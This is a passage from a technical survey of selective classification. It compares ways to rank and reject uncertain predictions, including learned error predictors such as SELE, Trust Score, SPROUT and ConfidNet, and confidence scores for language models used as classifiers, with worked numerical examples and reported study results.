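None of these procedures can improve how well a score ranks errors. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared the softmax score with Monte Carlo dropout on ImageNet. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with softmax and over 20% with dropout, so dropout would have to reject many more images to meet a 10% limit. In the worst case, no threshold meets the limit. For example, one network in the study of 84 ImageNet classifiers couldn't meet a 2% limit at any coverage until its logits were normalised.

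The choice of score matters less when the scores are of similar quality. Xu and colleagues tried the softmax score, the margin, entropy and the energy score. All four met the coverage and error limits, but entropy and energy gave the smallest prediction sets and the margin gave the largest.

### Easy and hard cases

The certified rate is an average over accepted cases, and it can hide large differences between them. Suppose accepted predictions are wrong 0.5% of the time on easy cases and 5.5% of the time on hard ones. If 10% of accepted cases are hard, the overall rate is

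$$0.9 \times 0.5\% + 0.1 \times 5.5\% = 1\%$$

With a large calibration set, the designer could certify an error rate only slightly above this. But a patient with a hard case still faces a 5.5% chance of a wrong answer. If hard cases can be recognised, the designer can certify them separately, with a stricter threshold. Each group then needs enough calibration examples for its own bound.

The average also fails when the mix of cases changes, as it did when the clinic in the first section started taking referrals. If half of the accepted cases are hard, the error rate is $0.5 \times 0.5\% + 0.5 \times 5.5\% = 3\%$, three times as high as before. Raising the confidence level doesn't help, because $\delta$ covers only an unlucky draw of calibration examples from the original mix.

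### Repairs for shifted data

Importance weighting can correct for a changed mix. Each calibration example gets a weight equal to how much more common its kind is in the new data. In the example, hard cases go from 10% to 50% and get a weight of 5, while easy cases go from 90% to 50% and get a weight of 5/9. The weighted error rate on the old calibration set is

$$0.9 \times \tfrac{5}{9} \times 0.5\% + 0.1 \times 5 \times 5.5\% = 3\%$$

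which is the correct rate for the new mix. The designer can then raise the threshold until the weighted rate, with its allowance for chance, is back under the limit.

Aldirawi and colleagues prove a bound for this method, but its allowance grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. If that weight is 5, keeping the allowance as small as it was without weighting takes 25 times as many calibration examples. The bound also assumes that the weights are known exactly and have an upper limit. A kind of case that never occurs in the original data can't be weighted. Designers have to estimate the weights, which adds an error that the bound doesn't cover. Capping very large weights makes the estimate steadier but generally biases it.

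Estimating the weights from unlabelled new inputs requires a further assumption, covariate shift, under which the mix of inputs may change but the chance of each label for a given input stays the same. If the hard cases also become harder, so that accepted predictions on them are wrong 8% of the time, the weighted estimate stays at 3% while the true error rate is 4.25%. Detecting this gap requires new labelled examples, and using them to certify a 1% limit again requires at least 299 accepted predictions.

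## Separate models that predict a classifier's errors

The wrappers in the last three sections mostly reject predictions in the order set by the classifier's own scores, but a second model can change that order. The designer runs the trained classifier on labelled examples that were not in its training data, marks each prediction right or wrong, and trains the second model to predict those marks. The system then rejects the predictions with the highest estimated chance of error.

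A separate model improves the ranking only if it can predict errors from information that the classifier's own score doesn't use. Suppose 1,000 predictions all have a certainty score of 0.9 and 100 of them are wrong, so the score is well calibrated. Of the 1,000 inputs, 200 came from an old scanner, and the classifier gets 80 of those wrong but only 20 of the other 800. A second model that takes the scanner into account can reject those 200 first and remove 80% of the errors, while one whose only input is the score can't distinguish between any of the 1,000 predictions. The unused information can also be in the classifier's own outputs, as the gains from logit normalisation showed.

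With two classes, a good enough error predictor also gives a better classifier, because the system can switch to the other label whenever the predicted chance of an error is above 50%. In the scanner example the chance is 40%, so rejecting makes sense but switching doesn't. A second model with the same inputs as the classifier should therefore help most when the classifier is too simple for the task and the designer can't replace it.

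### Classifiers that output only labels

Rule-based classifiers apply conditions such as "refuse the loan if the income is below 20,000 and there is an unpaid debt". They often output only yes or no, with no certainty score. Kim (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Rule-Based Models*, describes a second model that predicts the classifier's errors and needs only the inputs and a record of which predictions were right.

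The simplest candidate is logistic regression, which makes the log-odds of an error a weighted sum of the features. Kim argues against it because it extrapolates its confidence to regions without data. Suppose a single feature ranges from 0 to 10 in the labelled examples, and the error rate falls from 30% at 0 to 5% at 10. At 30, far from any example, the fitted curve gives an error rate below 0.1%. A confidence interval doesn't solve this, because if the slope is clearly negative, even the upper end of the interval approaches zero as the feature increases.

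Kim instead uses a Gaussian process, a random function $g$ that tends to have similar values at nearby inputs. The chance of an error at $x$ is

$$\pi(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g(x)}}$$

Fitting $g$ to the record of errors gives a mean and a variance at every input. The mean estimates the log-odds of an error, and the variance is high where labelled examples are sparse. Far from any examples, a typical Gaussian process reverts to its prior, which here is a 50% chance of an error with a high variance. The system can therefore reject an input either because errors are common near it or because there are too few labelled examples nearby to tell.

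One rule Kim tries rejects an input when the estimated log-odds are close to zero, so it also keeps predictions that are almost certainly wrong. That is reasonable only if the system then switches to the other label.

Kim illustrated the method by using wireless signal strengths to predict whether a device was in a particular indoor location. Kim trained a rule learner on one part of the input space and the Gaussian process on another. The Gaussian process's predictions were uncertain in the region without examples, as intended. But its estimates depend on its initial assumptions, so they are not reliable as probabilities, and the designer still has to set the thresholds on labelled data.

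### Monitors that use only the image

Scholz, Hauer and colleagues (2022), in *Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring*, train a small network, the monitor, to recognise images on which a given classifier has a high loss. The loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the classifier's probability for the correct class. A wrong prediction has a $p$ of at most 0.5 and therefore a loss of at least 0.69. They set the threshold for a high loss lower, for instance at 0.1, so the monitor is trained to reject every image whose correct class gets a probability below about 90%. This gives it many more examples of images to reject than the classifier's errors alone would. On the 10,000 test images of Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, the classifier was wrong on 12% but had a loss above 0.1 on 32%.

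The monitor rejected 37% of those test images, and the error rate among the rest was 3.3%. Random rejection would have left it at 12%. But the monitor achieved this largely by rejecting most images of certain garments. It accepted 953 of the 1,000 pairs of trousers, 227 of the 1,000 shirts and only 111 of the 1,000 coats, so the system has almost stopped recognising coats, which the overall error rate doesn't show.

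*MetaErr* (Totakura and Chakraborty, 2026) uses a similar design, with right and wrong as the labels. Because the second model needs only the image, the system can reject an input without running the classifier, which saves time if the classifier is large. The reported accuracies can't be correct, though. On CIFAR-10 the paper reports 92.5% accuracy at 70% coverage, but the classifier is right on only 64.1% of all images, so its accuracy at that coverage can't exceed 64.1/70, or 91.6%.

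### Learning the order of rejection

Rejection needs only the right order of predictions, and Franc and colleagues turn this into a definition. Let $r(x)$ be the expected loss of the classifier's prediction for $x$, which is the chance of an error if every error has a loss of 1. They work with an uncertainty score $s$, which is higher for more doubtful predictions. It is "proper" if, for every pair of inputs,

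$$r(x) < r(x') \;\Rightarrow\; s(x) < s(x')$$

Three inputs with error chances of 1%, 5% and 30% could have scores of 1, 2 and 3, or of −7, 0 and 100. Inputs with equal error chances can come in any order.

They propose two ways to learn such a score for any classifier. The first is loss regression, which fits $s(x)$ to the observed losses by least squares and so tries to estimate $r(x)$ itself. The second, called SELE, aims only at the order. If $\ell_i$ is 1 when prediction $i$ is wrong and 0 when it is right, the SELE loss on $n$ examples is

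$$\frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell_i \;\mathbf{1}[s(x_i) \leq s(x_j)]$$

For each error, the SELE loss counts the predictions that are at least as uncertain. In the example from the first section, the errors are at ranks 3, 7 and 9 of ten. The counts are 8, 4 and 2, so the loss is 14/100 = 0.14. A perfect ranking would have counts of 3, 2 and 1, for a loss of 0.06. When there are no ties, AURC is always between one and two times the SELE loss, and here it is 0.212. Apart from a small difference in how the area is calculated, the SELE loss is the same as AUGRC.

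The full algorithm is:

1. Run the trained classifier on new labelled examples and record $\ell_i$ for each.
2. Choose a form for the score. Franc and colleagues use a weighted sum of the input features, with separate weights for each predicted class.
3. Replace the indicator, which jumps between 0 and 1, with the smooth function $\log(1 + e^{s(x_j) - s(x_i)})$. It is small when error $i$ is much more uncertain than example $j$.
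4. Split the examples at random into chunks of about 500, because the full double sum has $n^2$ terms. Average the loss over the chunks, add a penalty for large weights and minimise the total.
5. Repeat with several penalty strengths and keep the one with the lowest AURC on separate validation examples.

Both methods provably find a proper score if the data are unlimited and the chosen form can represent one. In practice neither condition holds, so Franc and colleagues tested the methods on 11 datasets. The table shows results for five of them, with logistic regression as the classifier. AURC is in percent, and lower is better.

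| Dataset | Error rate without rejection | AURC, highest class probability | AURC, loss regression | AURC, SELE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover types | 27.6 | 16.5 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| Letters | 23.3 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| Bank marketing | 9.9 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Handwritten digits | 5.3 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Space shuttle | 3.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

SELE had the lowest AURC on nine of the 11 datasets, while loss regression was worse on average than the class probability that the classifier already provides. On the other two datasets, forest cover and digits, the class probability beat both learned scores. One likely reason is that each learned score is a single weighted sum, which can't reproduce the highest class probability when there are many classes, because that probability depends on all the classifier's linear outputs together. Adding the class probability to the second model's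 inputs would be an obvious fix.

The score may also have few errors to learn from. For the digits, about 3,300 examples were available for fitting it, and the classifier misclassified only about 175 of them. The score has 170 weights because each of the ten classes needs 16 for the features and one for the constant.

The gains were larger for support vector machines. On the letters, SELE lowered AURC from 10.2% to 6.1%. The baseline was easier to beat, however, because with more than two classes it was the highest linear output, which ignores how close the second-highest is. On all four two-class datasets, where the baseline was proportional to the distance to the boundary, SELE still lowered AURC by 12% to 28%.

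### Trust Score

A second model can also compare the prediction with the training examples, without learning from errors at all. Jiang and colleagues proposed Trust Score for this in 2018. It is the ratio

$$T(x) = \frac{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the nearest class other than } f(x)}{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the predicted class } f(x)}$$

where the distance to a class is measured to its training examples. Take the two clusters from the section on linear classifiers, with one training example at each centre. The near input is 1 unit from A and 3 units from B. If the classifier predicts A, Trust Score is 3/1 = 3. If it predicts B, Trust Score is 1/3, however high the classifier's own certainty is. For the far input, the score is 103/101, or about 1.02.

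When the classifier predicts the nearest class, Trust Score ranks inputs in the same order as relative similarity and Dasarathy's score. Its advantage is that it can wrap any classifier and drops below 1 when the prediction contradicts the nearest examples. For example, a logistic regression whose straight boundary is in the wrong place would get low scores for many of its errors.

Trust Score depends on distances between inputs being meaningful. Scholz and colleagues report that Jiang and colleagues found it worked on a simple dataset of digits but gave little or no improvement over the classifier's own confidence on data with more features, such as the larger digit images of MNIST.

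### SPROUT

Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026), in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, combine many such signals in an open-source tool called SPROUT. It needs the training data, the input and the classifier's outputs, but nothing from inside the classifier. It computes up to nine kinds of uncertainty measure:

- Two use the class probabilities: one minus the highest probability, and the entropy.
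- Two look for unusual inputs. One counts features outside their normal range, and the other checks how accurately an autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs its input) reproduces the input.
- One checks whether the classifier gives the same label to the nearest training examples.
- Four use other classifiers trained on the same data. Three of them measure whether those classifiers agree with the prediction, and the fourth is the entropy of a simple Bayesian classifier.

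A second model then uses these numbers to accept or reject the prediction. Its inputs are the same for every task, so it can train on errors from other datasets. For tabular data, Khokhar and colleagues ran nine classifiers on 26 datasets, mostly about network attacks, biometric spoofing and hardware failures. They trained a random forest on the resulting predictions, which numbered over 13 million, and tested it on five further datasets. They repeated this with five different choices of test datasets.

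SPROUT's best result was on a network-attack dataset, where a logistic regression misclassified 22.63% of inputs. SPROUT rejected 22.64% of the predictions, including every error, so it discarded almost no correct ones. For one image classifier on photographs of food, the monitor reduced undetected errors from 16.7% of all images to 3.3%. The reduction was small on photographs of flowers and facial expressions, so what the second model learns from other datasets doesn't always apply to new ones.

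These percentages are shares of all inputs, so the error rates among accepted inputs are higher. If the monitor rejected 20% of the food images, errors on 3.3% of all images would be errors on 4.1% of the accepted ones. The baseline is the same classifier without rejection, and any rejector reduces the number of errors that get through. A threshold on the highest class probability, set to the same coverage, would have been a better baseline.

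It is also unclear how much of the benefit requires a second model of errors. In the random forest for tabular data, the measures of agreement with other classifiers had 87% of the total importance, while the two based on class probabilities had 6%. One of those other classifiers is XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and is usually far more accurate on tables than logistic regression. A user who can run XGBoost as a check could use its predictions instead. SPROUT makes more sense when the user can't replace the classifier, for example because it is certified or belongs to a supplier. With the monitor, classification takes about four times as long for tabular data and about five times as long for images.

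### Models that use internal features

ConfidNet, which Corbière and colleagues proposed in 2019, is a small network trained to predict the probability that a neural classifier assigns to the true class, using the classifier's internal features as input. If the classifier assigns 0.70 to a wrong class and 0.25 to the right one, the softmax score is 0.70 but ConfidNet's target is 0.25. If the class with 0.70 were right, the target would also be 0.70. When the target is above 0.5, the prediction is always right, and when it is below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, the prediction is always wrong. Between these values, the prediction can be right or wrong.

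The true class is unknown when the classifier is in use, so the system relies on ConfidNet's estimate. Like the loss threshold of Scholz and colleagues, ConfidNet's target provides more information per example than a right-or-wrong label. Franc and colleagues report that Corbière and colleagues found a lower AURC with ConfidNet than with the softmax score or Trust Score. Franc and colleagues also tested the same target in a simple linear model on top of logistic regression. Its average rank among the four scores was 2.4, compared with 1.4 for SELE and 2.7 for the highest class probability. The 11 datasets were too few to establish whether it really differed from either.

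Other second models, like the probes researchers use on language models, take signals from several hidden layers. Rabanser and Papernot recommend such learned scores for improving the ranking, but their main CIFAR-100 comparison didn't include any.

A fair test of a classifier's internal information would keep the classifier, the labelled examples and the type of second model fixed, and vary only whether the second model gets that information in addition to the classifier's outputs. A study of chest radiographs did this for one internal signal and also checked whether the result held at other hospitals.

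### An error detector at a new hospital

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) describe that study in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two networks, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16, on radiographs from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States, then tested them on new patients from the same hospital, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each radiograph, the networks decided whether each of up to 12 findings, such as an enlarged heart, was present. The main analysis covers "flags", the decisions that a finding was present. Between 47% and 66% of these were wrong, depending on the network and site.

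The basic error detector was a logistic regression that used two signals from the network's output: its distance from the threshold for a flag, and how much it changed when the image was mirrored. The extended detector added a signal from a saliency map, which marks the parts of the image that contributed most to the decision. This signal, enrichment, is the share of the map's weight that lies in the chest, divided by the share of the image that the chest covers. If the chest covers 40% of the image and has 80% of the weight, enrichment is 2. Many people expect a low value to indicate an error, because the network has relied on something outside the chest.

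Chapagai and colleagues fitted both detectors on half of the NIH test patients and applied them unchanged everywhere else. The AUROC for separating right flags from wrong ones was:

| Site | Output distance alone, DenseNet | Enrichment alone, DenseNet | Change from adding enrichment, DenseNet | Change from adding enrichment, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 | 0.000 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 | +0.005 |
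| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 | +0.002 |

The confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 for either network at any site. For flags, enrichment was almost uncorrelated with the output distance, so it was new information, but it had little to do with errors. False flags, like correct ones, usually came from strong evidence inside the chest. A better ranking therefore requires information that the score doesn't already use, and that information must also be related to errors.

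The extra signal made the DenseNet detector worse in Hanoi. At NIH, flags with high enrichment were slightly more likely to be wrong after adjusting for the output signals, so the detector learned to rate them as more likely errors. In Hanoi, such flags were more likely to be right. Chapagai and colleagues think much of this reversal came from a different mix of findings, because the relation was close to zero within individual findings at both places. Refitting the detector on labelled cases from Hanoi corrected for the reversal, but the gain over the output signals was only 0.009, which could be due to chance.

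Local refitting did help with missed findings. Adding enrichment then raised AUROC by 0.030 for DenseNet and 0.052 for ViT at Stanford, and by 0.024 for DenseNet in Hanoi.

The output distance was a modest signal, but it worked at every site. Keeping the half of DenseNet's flags with the largest distance lowered the share of false flags in Hanoi from 56.6% to 42.1%. Keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it only to 50.3%.

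The study tested a single number from inside the network. A second model that used all 1,024 of DenseNet's final features might detect more errors, but it could also more easily learn relations that hold only at the training hospital. CANARY's distance signal kept its small advantage on shifted images, and CANARY fits only one weight to combine that signal with softmax.

### Loss prediction and multicalibration

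If no second model can beat the classifier's own score, the score may already be good. Rabanser and Papernot make this precise with a 2025 result from Gollakota and colleagues about multicalibration. A score is multicalibrated if it is calibrated within each of many subgroups as well as overall. The score in the scanner example is calibrated overall, since 90% of the predictions with a score of 0.9 are right. But of those predictions, 60% are right for the old scanner and 97.5% for the rest, so the score isn't multicalibrated.

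A second model can predict a classifier's loss better than the classifier's own score does exactly when the score fails multicalibration, meaning that it is too high or too low in some subgroup that the second model can represent. If the scanner isn't among the second model's inputs and leaves no trace in the image, the score will pass the test despite the problem.

Passing is evidence only that a score has a low ranking error. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that a score that passes is close to the perfect accepted-error curve, which is too strong because label noise also keeps a score away from that curve.

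Passing is even weaker evidence in small samples. Suppose a classifier is wrong 5% of the time overall but 10% of the time in a subgroup with 40 held-out examples. We would expect four errors in that subgroup instead of two, but 22% of samples would have two or fewer, so the subgroup would look normal or better. Chance can also make an ordinary subgroup look error-prone. Among 100 subgroups of 40 examples that all have the ordinary 5% error rate, about five will have five or more errors. A second model that searches through many subgroups will fit these chance differences as if they were real. Its advantage therefore counts only if it also appears on labelled examples not used to fit it.

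### Finding enough errors to learn from

The more accurate a classifier is, the fewer errors there are to train the second model on. A classifier with a 1% error rate on 5,000 held-out examples yields 50 errors. The classifier's own training data are a poor substitute for held-out examples, because the classifier was fitted to them and makes unusually few errors on them.

The examples held out for the uncertainty score could have been used to improve the classifier instead. In most of their experiments, Franc and colleagues used 40% of the data for the classifier, 40% for the uncertainty score and 20% for testing. They compared the learned scores with the class probabilities of a classifier trained on only 40% of the data. A user with a fixed amount of data would also want to know how well a classifier trained on all 80% ranks its errors. If the user also needs a guaranteed error rate, setting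 the threshold requires further examples that neither model has used.

Cross-fitting avoids some of this waste. *A Model-Agnostic Heuristics for Selective Classification* (Pugnana and Ruggieri, 2023) uses it only to estimate which threshold will give a chosen coverage, for classifiers with two classes. Its method, SCROSS, ranks predictions by the highest class probability and doesn't train an error predictor. It divides the training data into five parts, and scores each part with a classifier trained on the other four, so no example is scored by a classifier that trained on it. The threshold for 80% coverage is roughly the 20th percentile of these scores. To make the threshold slightly more stable, SCROSS takes a weighted average of the percentile of all the scores (weight 0.71) and the mean of the percentiles of two random halves (weight 0.29). The final classifier trains on all the data.

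Pugnana and Ruggieri compared SCROSS with the usual approach, which sets the threshold on a separate validation set, and with two neural networks trained to reject. They used seven tabular datasets, mostly about credit, and one set of photographs, and tested six target coverages on each. SCROSS came closest to the target coverage in 19 of the 48 tests, and the validation-set approach in 11. On the tabular data, the two methods' accuracy on accepted cases never differed by more than 0.6 percentage points. SCROSS took between five and nine times as long to train.

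The same procedure could show whether the prediction for each training example was right or wrong, and an error predictor could train on those results. The results would come from five classifiers, each trained on less data than the final one. These classifiers would make somewhat more errors than the final classifier, and not always the same ones.

Cross-fitting doesn't protect against changes in the data. At a target coverage of 75%, SCROSS accepted 85% of cases in one set of loans and 62% in another. The applicants may have changed, since the three tabular datasets with the largest deviations all had test cases from a later period than the training cases. A more precise estimate of the threshold for the earlier applicants would not have corrected for such a change. Pugnana and Ruggieri suggest instead that the low coverage arose because defaults were rare.

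## Language models as classifiers, with and without access to their internals

A large language model can act as a classifier if the prompt lists the labels and asks for one of them. Many users can reach such a model only through a supplier's interface, which shows them the reply but not the probabilities behind it or the hidden states, which are the numbers that the network's layers compute on the way to an answer. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) tested nine models on yes/no tasks in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, and only two exposed token probabilities. The supplier therefore often decides whether a model-specific measure is possible, and users who see only the text have to use scores computed from it.

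### Four scores for one message

A shop might use a language model to label customer messages as praise or complaint. If the model labels "Fast delivery, shame about the colour" a complaint, the shop could get a certainty score for that label in four ways.

- **Stated confidence.** The prompt asks for a number from 0 to 100 along with the label, and the model writes "complaint, 95".
- **Agreement.** The shop sends the same prompt several times with random sampling switched on, and takes the share of answers with the most common label. If four of five answers are "complaint", the score is 4/5 = 0.8.
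- **Token probability.** A language model writes text in pieces called tokens, and computes a softmax probability for every possible next token. The score is the probability of the token that names the label. If "complaint" has 0.76, "praise" 0.19 and all other tokens 0.05, the score is 0.76, or 0.80 if only the two labels count.
- **A probe.** This is a small error predictor like those in the previous section, usually a logistic regression, that takes the hidden states as its inputs.

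| Score | Access needed | Cost per message | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text only | One call, slightly longer | Nearly every answer gets the same high number |
| Agreement among $k$ answers | Text only | $k$ calls | The model repeats the same mistake |
| Token probability | Probabilities of output tokens | One call | Close to 1 once the model has reasoned its way to a label |
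| Probe | Hidden states and labelled examples | One call and a trivial calculation | Works poorly on new tasks |

Agreement and token probability are closely related. If the model writes the label straight away and samples at a temperature of 1, each answer is a random draw from the token probabilities. Agreement among five answers is then a rough estimate of the token probability, which a single call could have provided exactly. If a label's probability is 0.8, all five answers give that label about a third of the time ($0.8^5 = 0.33$), which makes the agreement score 1 instead of 0.8. The two scores measure different things only when the model reasons in writing first. Each answer then follows its own reasoning, while the token probability describes only the last step.

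### When the model repeats a mistake

Another customer writes, "Lovely, my parcel is only three weeks late this time." If the model misses the sarcasm 98% of the time, there is a 90% chance that all five answers are "praise", which gives a score of 1. Drawing 100 answers wouldn't help, because the score would settle near 0.98. Agreement measures how consistently the model gives a label, so no threshold can separate a wrong label from a correct one with the same score.

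*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a model's default answer a self-consistent error if it is wrong and 15 sampled answers all agree with it in meaning. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that in that study, a score based on disagreement had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors where the samples varied, but 0.46 for self-consistent ones. The second figure nearly follows from the definition, since no correct answer can have higher agreement than a unanimous error. How much this matters in practice depends on how common such errors are.

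Althoubi's own experiments suggest that written reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. Althoubi used Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, because their reasoning can be switched off without changing the model, and drew eight answers to each question. The experiments measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. If six of the eight answers are wrong, five of them B and one C, this chance is (5 × 4)/(6 × 5) = 0.67. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options, it rose from 0.65 to 0.77 for the smaller model when reasoning was on. On MMLU-Pro, whose questions have ten options, it rose from 0.60 to 0.75. It rose in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks and both model sizes.

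Reasoning also made errors rarer. The smaller model got fewer than half its answers right on 47% of GPQA-Diamond questions without reasoning and on 34% with it. On MMLU-Pro, reasoning raised its accuracy from 76% to 83% but lowered the AUROC of agreement from 0.85 to 0.72. The lower AUROC doesn't mean a user should switch reasoning off, because reasoning leaves fewer errors to catch.

Some agreement between samples is unrelated to the content of the answers. Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Ding in which shuffling the answer options lowered the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%, so the model had partly been choosing a position in the list. In the same study, GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA-Diamond questions where its agreement was above 0.8. That figure is rough because the runs came from students' coursework with no record of the exact model version. A shop could at least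 change the order of its labels between samples, so that a model choosing by position would give different answers.

### The on-device model

An August 2026 study, *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* by Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, tested a model for which text really is all a developer gets. It is Apple's general-purpose model of about 3 billion parameters, which runs on the user's own device and doesn't expose its probabilities. Its stated confidence averaged about 99 out of 100 and barely beat guessing. Agreement among five answers did much better:

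| Certainty score | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.529 | 0.519 |
| Length of the answer | 0.513 | 0.680 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.749 | 0.789 |

TriviaQA (trivia questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems) both require open-ended answers, so these figures may not hold for tasks with fixed labels.

Pandey and colleagues then chose an agreement threshold on separate questions and applied it to 103 new factual questions. The model answered 44 of these correctly (42.7% accuracy). The system accepted 29 answers (28.2% coverage), of which 24 were correct (82.8% accuracy). It rejected 54 of the 59 wrong answers, but also 20 of the 44 correct ones. Because only 29 answers were accepted, five of them wrong, the true error rate among accepted answers could be as high as about 33%, according to the binomial bound at 95% confidence.

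The system also reduced confident invented answers from 75% to 2.6% on 76 questions built on a false premise, such as a question about something that doesn't exist. Part of this drop came from general strictness, since the system rejected 97% of these questions but had also rejected 72% of the ordinary ones.

Stated confidence is sometimes better than this. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.71 for a Gemma model's stated confidence and found that it reflected more than the token probabilities.

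### Fixed labels reverse the order

*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) contains the comparison closest to the shop's task. It uses four datasets with fixed labels: film reviews in two classes, film reviews in five classes, questions sorted by topic, and products sorted by how well they match a search. The table gives the average AUROC, and it also gives the number of tokens used relative to asking Qwen3-32B for the label alone.

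| Certainty score | Qwen3-32B, direct answer | Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, direct answer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.661 | 0.659 | 0.691 | 1.7 |
| Stated confidence, two best labels requested | 0.689 | 0.682 | 0.710 | 2.3 |
| Stated confidence, mean of four answers | 0.678 | 0.688 | 0.705 | 6.8 |
| Agreement among four answers | 0.573 | 0.622 | 0.579 | 4.0 |
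| Token probability | 0.623 | 0.529 | not available | 1.0 |

Here stated confidence beats agreement, the opposite of the on-device result, and costs less than half as much. Both models are well behind the best current ones, so the exact values may be different for newer models.

Ties explain much of why agreement among samples performs poorly. A model that answers directly with one of a few labels tends to give the same one every time. If 97% of right predictions and 85% of wrong ones are unanimous, a score that only separates unanimous answers from the rest has an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.97 − 0.85)/2 = 0.56. Token probability does better because it can separate predictions that tie on four samples. When the model reasons before answering, agreement does better than token probability, because the reasoning has usually determined the label by the time the model writes it.

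Althoubi makes the stronger claim that a high probability for the answer predicts an error when the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasons. The evidence is the probability's negative weight in a linear combination of six signals. This weight shows only what the probability adds once agreement and the other signals are known, so it doesn't establish that a high probability predicts an error on its own. The AUROC of 0.529 from Merdjanovska and colleagues is more direct evidence, and it suggests that the probability is nearly useless after reasoning rather than misleading.

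None of the scores in the table is good, probably partly because the choice between labels such as "positive" and "very positive" is a matter of judgement. A model that sets the boundary between them differently from the annotators will make the same mistake every time with full confidence.

Fixed labels also allow lucky guesses, which no score can tell from unlucky ones. Althoubi works out the resulting limit for a model that either knows the answer or guesses evenly. If $a$ is the accuracy and $c$ the chance that a guess is right, the share of questions the model knows is $K = (a-c)/(1-c)$, and the highest possible AUROC is

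$$\frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}$$

With two labels, a model with 70% accuracy answers 40% of the questions reliably and gets half of the rest right by chance, which limits the AUROC to 0.79. For open-ended questions, a guess is almost never right, so the limit is close to 1. An AUROC of 0.75 is therefore mediocre on trivia questions but nearly the best possible on a hard two-label task. A score could exceed the limit if it were lower on questions where the model does worse than guessing.

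Agreement between answers can still be a useful confidence measure when the options are fixed. Using eight answers per question, Althoubi found AUROCs from 0.61 to 0.80 on GPQA-Diamond and from 0.72 to 0.87 on MMLU-Pro across eight combinations of model and reasoning mode. Unlike sentiment grading, these questions have one correct answer.

### Too few thresholds

Stated confidence is also coarse on fixed labels, a weakness that AUROC only partly reflects. On the two-class film reviews, Qwen3-32B used only eight different confidence values, and it gave exactly 95% for more than half of the reviews. One threshold gave an accepted error rate of 2.1% at 76% coverage, and the next gave 1.3% at 60% coverage, so a user who wanted at most 2% errors had to reject 40% of the reviews.

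Merdjanovska and colleagues fix this by using the probabilities of the digits. If the model writes "95", with probabilities of 0.7 for 9 and 0.3 for 8 as the first digit and 1 for 5 as the second, the score is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 + 5 = 92. The same user then had to reject only 28% of the reviews. AUROC hardly changed, from 0.661 to 0.670 on average over the four datasets. The method needs token probabilities, so users who see only the text can't use it.

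Asking language models to state their confidence with more decimals doesn't help either. When Sun and colleagues tried this, the ranking of positive and negative cases got worse in all six combinations of model and dataset they tested. Over their full set of 25 combinations, stated confidence offered a median of six thresholds. They also asked each model ten sub-questions about every input and combined the answers with a logistic regression trained on labelled examples. This raised the median to 228 thresholds but required ten times as many calls, and selection didn't improve overall. AURC was better for plain stated confidence in 12 of the 25 combinations and for the ten sub-questions in 10.

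The sub-questions mainly helped weak models. When Llama-3.1-8B judged whether one sentence follows from another, they reduced its AURC from 0.257 to 0.099. But the regression also changes the predictions, and the model's own labels were only 66% accurate, so some of that gain comes from better accuracy.

Coarse scores can also distort a comparison. When Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five scores, agreement ranked first if they drew the accuracy-reject curve with straight lines between the available thresholds, but last if they drew it in steps. So many predictions tie at full agreement that its curve has no points at low coverage, and a straight line fills the gap with accuracies that no threshold can achieve.

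### Token probabilities and probes on open-ended questions

Studies with access to the model's internals mostly use open-ended questions. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of factual questions. A score based on the probabilities of the answer's first token had an average AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for agreement in meaning among several answers and 0.700 for stated confidence. One call with token probabilities was slightly better than many calls without them. This result may not carry over to fixed labels, where token probability reached only 0.623.

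Probes can do better still. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), which used the small model Gemma 3 4B, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554 and the entropy of the token probabilities had one of 0.701. On the same items, the AUROCs of six probes ranged from 0.619 to 0.837, depending on the layer and token they read, and the paper's main probe reached 0.805.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence, a probe and agreement among ten answers on the same 842 factual and mathematical questions. After calibration, agreement had the lowest Brier score at 0.147, followed by the probe at 0.152 and stated confidence at 0.171. Stated confidence had the lowest ECE, however, because its calibrated values stayed close to the average accuracy and gave little information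 about individual answers. The comparison is somewhat unfair to probes, since this one was trained to predict whether the model's ten answers would disagree, not whether the answer was right.

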